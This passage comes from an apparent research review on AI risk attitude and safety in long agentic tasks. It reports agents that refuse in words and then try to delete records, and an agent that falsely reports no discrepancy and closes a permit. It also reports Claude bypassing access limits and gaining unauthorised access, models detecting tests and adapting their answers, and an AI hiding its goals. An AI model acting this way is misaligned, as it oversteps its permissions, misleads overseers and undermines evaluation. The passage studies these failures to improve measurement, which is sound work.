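Gemma-4-31B refused every favourable gamble, which shows that training can produce blanket caution. Even a perfectly calibrated CARA agent could have good reason to refuse a deal. Suppose it is 95% sure of receiving a salary worth $394 if it keeps quiet. Humans offer it $1,000 more to reveal its true goals, but it believes there is a 10% chance that they would break their promise and stop its salary too. Keeping quiet has an expected utility of about −0.07 and confessing about −0.10, so the agent keeps quiet. A bigger payment would not change its mind, because no payment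 could make up for the 10% chance of ending up with nothing. Humans would have to make the offer more credible, for instance by guaranteeing the salary whatever the AI reveals.

The tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Dhoot and colleagues do not measure this problem, because they count the moderate lottery as cooperation and offer no option to say nothing. Adding that option would show whether a trained model accepts deals or only avoids rebellion.

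Another critic argued that an AI that depends on its developers for its income faces a small continuing risk that they will cut it off, by mistake or after a change of policy. Over many years, this risk might exceed the one-off risk of an escape attempt. Thornley answered that a CARA agent with a = 0.01 cares almost entirely about its next $400 or so. At $10 a day it would earn that in 40 days, and the chance of losing its income in that time is small, whereas an escape attempt could fail at once. This reply depends on the AI staying close to CARA, and not drifting towards CRRA, as its savings grow.

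## Long tasks carried out with tools

Developers increasingly use models as agents that write software, search the web or manage files over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended. Evaluators would most like a caution score to hold for these long tasks, but the tasks have little in common with a lottery.

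An agent working on a long task isn't told the odds. A request to overwrite an old settings file doesn't come with a stated 2% chance of taking a website down, so the agent has to notice the risk before its attitude to risk can matter. Its context also fills up, and a safety instruction that appears once at the top may have hundreds of pages of tool output after it. Stopping also leaves the task unfinished, a drawback that turning down a lottery doesn't have.

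### How small risks add up

An agent with a 1% chance of doing something harmful at each of 100 independent steps has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of doing harm at least once, even though it is as cautious at step 100 as at step 1. To keep the total risk over 100 steps down to 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.01%.

The result depends heavily on the risk at each step being independent of the others. Suppose instead that an agent misreads its instructions in 1% of tasks, causing harm at every step of those tasks and none in the rest. The average risk per step is still 1%, but only 1% of tasks end in harm, however long they are. Real agents probably fall somewhere between these cases, so an evaluator can't calculate the risk of a long task from short tests alone.

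A cautious agent may knowingly accept risks that add up over a long task. Suppose that skipping a check saves time worth $1 but has a 1% chance of causing a $50 loss. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 values each skip at about 35 cents and 100 independent skips at about $35. If it skips a check at every step, 1% of its one-step tasks and 63% of its 100-step tasks will include at least one loss, even though its attitude to risk is the same in both.

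Clean results in short tests are weak evidence that an AI will be safe in long tasks. After 300 one-step tests without harm, an evaluator can rule out a risk above 1% per step with 95% confidence, but a risk just below 1% would still make harm likely in a 100-step task. Testing the full task is more informative. If 59 independent runs of 100 steps pass without harm, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such runs end in harm.

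### Four turns and ten turns

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave under pressure in 1,072 simulated work situations. Each situation gives the agent a job, a set of simulated tools and a boundary it should not cross. GPT-5.4 plays a user who presses the agent to hurry, and adapts each message to what the agent has just done. GPT-5.4 also judges whether the agent crossed the boundary. Across 12 models, it judged 47.1% of runs unsafe.

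In one situation, an agent that has to update a building permit checks the records, which show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. After two more messages from the impatient user, it reports that it found no discrepancy and closes the permit. The agent might have gambled, lost track of what it had read or given in to the user, and the outcome alone doesn't show which.

These runs were limited to four turns, each made up of a user message and an agent response. To find out whether longer runs would expose more failures, Jia and colleagues compared limits of four and ten turns in 180 situations, using five models. Each situation had the same model and instructions under both limits. The last column below shows the calculated result if every run used all its turns and had the same risk on each turn.

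| Type of situation | Number | Unsafe, limit of 4 | Unsafe, limit of 10 | Expected at 10 with a constant risk per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% | 76% |
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 92% |
| The other 14 types | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% | 60% |

Long-horizon instability means an agent becomes unreliable as errors build up over many steps. Objective drift means it gradually abandons its original goal. The researchers expected both to be especially sensitive to length, but only long-horizon instability became more common.

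The overall increase is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but it depends on few cases. The published p-values imply that 17 situations went from safe to unsafe and six went from unsafe to safe. In the long-horizon category, six became unsafe and none became safe. Among the remaining 145 situations, 11 became unsafe and six became safe, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The whole increase could come from agents having more turns in which to fail. Unsafe outcomes rose by much less than a constant risk per turn would predict, so the results are no evidence that agents become more dangerous with each turn. They don't rule this out, because ten turns was only a maximum and some runs ended earlier. The situations also differ, so an agent that resists the user for four turns may be in one where it would resist for ten.

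Jia and colleagues analysed 170 unsafe runs and found that 54.7% went wrong in the first two turns. With a limit of four turns, a constant risk per turn would also put slightly more than half of the failures there, so the timing doesn't establish whether the risk changes from turn to turn.

The longer limit also gives the user more chances to pressure the agent, so the experiment tests whether the agent resists a persistent user. An agent working alone on a long task might behave differently. To separate the effect of pressure from that of task length, researchers could add a neutral user who sends the same number of messages without pressure. They could also report, for each turn, what share of the ongoing, previously safe runs became unsafe. If that share rose over successive turns with the neutral user, it would be evidence that the agent's behavior changes as the task goes on.

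### Refusing in words, then acting

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, looked for agents whose actions differ from their stated intentions. They gave seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to ten turns with access to files and a code-running tool. One of the four tasks was to delete a patient's record "just for fun".

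Six of the seven models objected to deleting the patient record, but four of those six went on to use their tools. In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient file several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, refused and took no action. Mistral 7B, the seventh model, did not refuse but also took no action.

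Yu and colleagues call this pattern safety drift, but they note that their main measure doesn't capture drift directly. It compares a model's words with its actions over a whole run and doesn't track change over time. It also counts any tool call as a failure in this task, so an agent that only read the file would get the same score as one that tried to delete the record. Each model attempted the task only once under the conditions reported, so the results can't show how often any of them would do this.

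The software around the model may also contribute. The researchers note that a refusal did not end the run, so the program kept asking the model for a next action. They propose a separate check that compares each tool call with the agent's statements and can stop the run. When they replayed the recorded failures, the check flagged every one before the harmful step. But the check reused the logic of their scoring tool, so it might do worse on new cases.

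Some agents also repeated tool calls. GPT-4o made the same call at least three times in a row in all three harmful tasks, and Llama 3.1 did so even when calculating an average profit that it had already worked out correctly. Repeating a call that has a small chance of causing damage increases the total risk. An observer could mistake the repetition for persistence or daring, as with the failed tool calls described in *Feedback That Backfires*.

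Neither behaviour provides much evidence about risk attitude. The deletion task offers no prize and no odds, so the agents were not choosing between a gamble and a safe amount. They violated a restriction they had just stated. The result shows that a written refusal, like a questionnaire answer, can be a poor guide to what a model will do next.

### Does drift level off?

A model does not necessarily stray further from its instructions as a conversation gets longer. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three open models departed from GPT-4.1, which served as the standard of goal-consistent behaviour. At each turn, the study compared each open model's probabilities for the next word with GPT-4.1's.

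In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while new messages asked for a chattier tone and personal anecdotes. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. The divergence from GPT-4.1 rose and fell but did not keep growing over eight to ten turns.

Reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model's rating of how well the responses fitted the customer's goal and character rose by about half to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

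Dongre and colleagues explain the levelling off by a force that pulls a model back towards its goal. They fitted the change in divergence from one turn to the next as

ΔD = a + bD

where D is the current divergence. If b is negative, high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise, and the two balance at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4.

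Random variation around a fixed level would also make b negative. If each turn's divergence is independent of the last, a lower value will probably follow an unusually high one, and b will be about −1. Without reminders, the fitted values ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. The data therefore support the finding that divergence did not keep growing, but they are weak evidence that a force corrects it.

The fitted levels with reminders are even less certain. For Llama 3.1 8B, b was −2.44, which would turn any departure from the fitted level of 17.6 into one 44% larger in the opposite direction, so the process would never settle there. For Llama 3.1 70B, the fitted level rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The simple averages are better evidence that reminders work.

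These results don't conflict with those of Jia and colleagues. Even if an agent's conduct never changes, the chance that it has done harm can grow as a task goes on, as the 1% example shows. The two studies also measure different things. Dongre and colleagues measured average divergence in wording, which a single dangerous command among hundreds of ordinary ones might hardly affect, and none of their tasks tested safety or willingness to gamble.

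### A trading agent and its risk check

Feedback during a task can make an agent look more cautious. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) had five models make 52 weekly decisions about how much to invest in the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ethereum, using past prices. An automatic check reduced or blocked trades that exceeded its limits. Before each decision, the model read a report of recent interventions and losses.

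In the first quarter of the run, the check intervened in every decision by every model. By the last quarter, the intervention rate had fallen to 0.769 for GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and to 0.692 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each quarter has only 13 decisions, so the drop is three interventions for four of the models and four for Gemini. The models also faced the same market in the same weeks, so their results are not independent.

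To test whether the reports caused the change, Xue repeated the experiment with invented reports and with no reports. The table shows the total size of each model's target positions, as a share of its account, early and late in the run. The early figures are calculated from the published late figures and changes.

| Model | True reports | Invented reports | No reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 142% to 90% | 152% to 97% | 142% to 97% |
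| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% to 61% | 141% to 89% | 130% to 101% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 155% to 107% | 157% to 102% | 157% to 102% |
| GLM-5 | 150% to 100% | 151% to 100% | 145% to 110% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167% to 99% | 172% to 109% | 173% to 117% |

Every model sought smaller positions by the end, even without reports, so what the models learned about the check can't explain most of the decrease. True reports seem to have affected Gemini most, which sought much smaller positions from the start.

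Losses alone don't easily explain the fall in the share invested either. With true reports, the models lost between 12.5% and 30.8% of their money. If its beliefs hadn't changed, an agent with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) would keep the same share of its account invested after such losses, and one with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would invest a larger share. A smaller share could mean that the models had become more pessimistic about the market, were trying to preserve a minimum balance, or had become more risk-averse. Xue didn't test the models' attitude to risk with an unrelated gamble.

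An agent can also trigger fewer interventions without becoming less willing to take risks. If it learns the limit and always requests exactly that amount, it will never trigger the check, even if it would invest far more without one. Such an agent might be respecting the restriction or just predicting accurately which requests will pass.

Xue also gave three models false reports of severe problems. Their target positions late in the run were smaller than with true reports, by 3.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude and 13.5 for Gemini. The shift for GPT-5.5 is too small to interpret, because its late positions in two runs with true reports differed by 4 points (90% and 94%). If the larger shifts are real, someone who controls an agent's feedback can make the agent look more cautious by giving it false beliefs.

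Mistaken beliefs can also make an agent look bold. In a separate test with 51 stocks, GPT-5.5 at times targeted positions worth 160% of its account in the two classes of shares in Google's parent company. Their prices moved almost identically, with a correlation of 0.994. At that correlation, the combined return of two equal holdings has a standard deviation about 41% higher than if the holdings were independent, with the same size and volatility. An agent that treats them as independent therefore takes much more risk than it estimates.

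### Conduct outside simulated tasks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around access restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

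Such a report shows that these actions happen, but a list of cases can't show how often per task or per step. It also can't show whether Claude made a decision about risk, by weighing the possible harm and accepting it, or instead failed to notice the harm or treated the restriction as an obstacle to finishing the job.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that believes it is in a test may also believe that its actions have no real consequences. Suppose an action is worth $50 to a risk-neutral agent but has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage. If the agent is sure that the damage would be real, the expected cost is $100 and it refuses. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that everything is simulated, the expected cost falls to $40 and it goes ahead, even though its attitude to risk hasn't changed.

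Suspicion can also make a model look safer than it is. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Evaluators therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that models always behave worse, or always behave better, in real use than in tests.

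Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

The model's belief that the setting was not real does not seem to fully explain its offensive actions. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This is a single transcript from an exercise in which the model was instructed to attack a system, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But editing transcripts this way is useful because it changes how real the situation looks while keeping the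 choice the same.

Making tests safer can make them easier for a model to recognise. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects real websites, but a simulated web has to be very convincing, since inconsistent data or tool responses can show a model that it is being tested.

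### Unsafe actions are not a measure of risk attitude

The rate of unsafe actions in a long task does not by itself measure an agent's risk attitude, because it also depends on how often dangers arise, whether the agent detects them, how likely it estimates them to be, how much weight it gives to finishing and whether it follows restrictions. Agents with the same attitude can therefore have very different rates, and an agent's rate can change with the length of the task.

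Jia and colleagues analysed 170 unsafe runs. They attributed 48 mainly to poor reasoning about what the agent had authority to do, 40 to pressure from the user and 29 to misreading the context. Only 26 were attributed mainly to poor reasoning about consequences, the cause that comes closest to misjudging a risk.

In the same study, less safe agents finished fewer tasks, which suggests they weren't simply taking more risks to get the job done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unsafe in 0.9% of runs and fully or partly completed its task in 53.6%, while the figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 92.9% and 16.5%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between unsafe conduct and completion was −0.85. Weaker models may be worse at both following rules and doing the work, so competence could explain much of the difference in safety.

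Greater risk aversion can make an agent less safe. For example, a risk-averse AI might prefer stealing $10 to cooperating for an uncertain $394. In a long task, asking for permission may be the uncertain option, because the agent could miss its deadline while it waits for an answer.

### Measuring the attitude before, during and after

None of these studies measured an agent's risk attitude separately from its behavior on the task. An experiment could separate the two by offering the agent an unrelated gamble before, during and after a long task.

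The gamble should have stated odds and the same stakes each time, and should fit naturally into the work. For example, an agent with its own computing budget might choose between a supplier with a fixed price and one that charges $10 or $100 with equal probability. A risk-neutral agent would accept a fixed price of up to $55, and a CARA agent with a = 0.01 would accept up to about $65. Researchers could vary the fixed price to find the price at which the agent switches suppliers.

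Asking during the task could change how the agent carries on. With a language model, researchers can avoid this by copying the whole context at, say, step 50 and putting the question to the copy while the original continues. They can use further copies to ask how likely the next action is to cause harm and whether the agent thinks it is in a test. After the task, they should repeat the gamble twice, once with the full record in the context and once in a fresh conversation. If the model's weights haven't changed, only the answer given with the full record can reflect what happened in the task.

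Comparison runs would help explain any change. Some should replace the record with neutral text of the same length, some should change earlier failures into successes, and some should tell the agent that it has already met its goal. The agent's budget should be the same at each measurement.

| Result late in the task | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent takes more risks in its work and thinks harm is less likely, but treats the unrelated gamble as before | Its beliefs have changed |
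| It takes more risks only while its goal is unmet, with the same beliefs and the same response to the gamble | The goal is affecting its choices |
| Its response to the gamble changes just as much after neutral text | The length of the context is affecting its answers |
| Its response to the gamble changes only after the real record, with the same budget and goal | Its risk attitude may have changed within this context |

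The experiment would need many separate runs. Asking 50 copies of the model at the same point in one run gives a precise answer about that run, but another run may unfold differently. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in safe choices from 80% to 70% between two independent groups, researchers would need about 290 runs in each group. Comparing the same runs early and late could require fewer.

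The same experiment could test whether risk attitude affects safety. Researchers could train copies of one model to have different degrees of risk aversion, confirm the difference with the unrelated gamble, and give all the copies the same long task. If the more risk-averse copies crossed just as many boundaries, making agents more risk-averse would not make them safer in that task.
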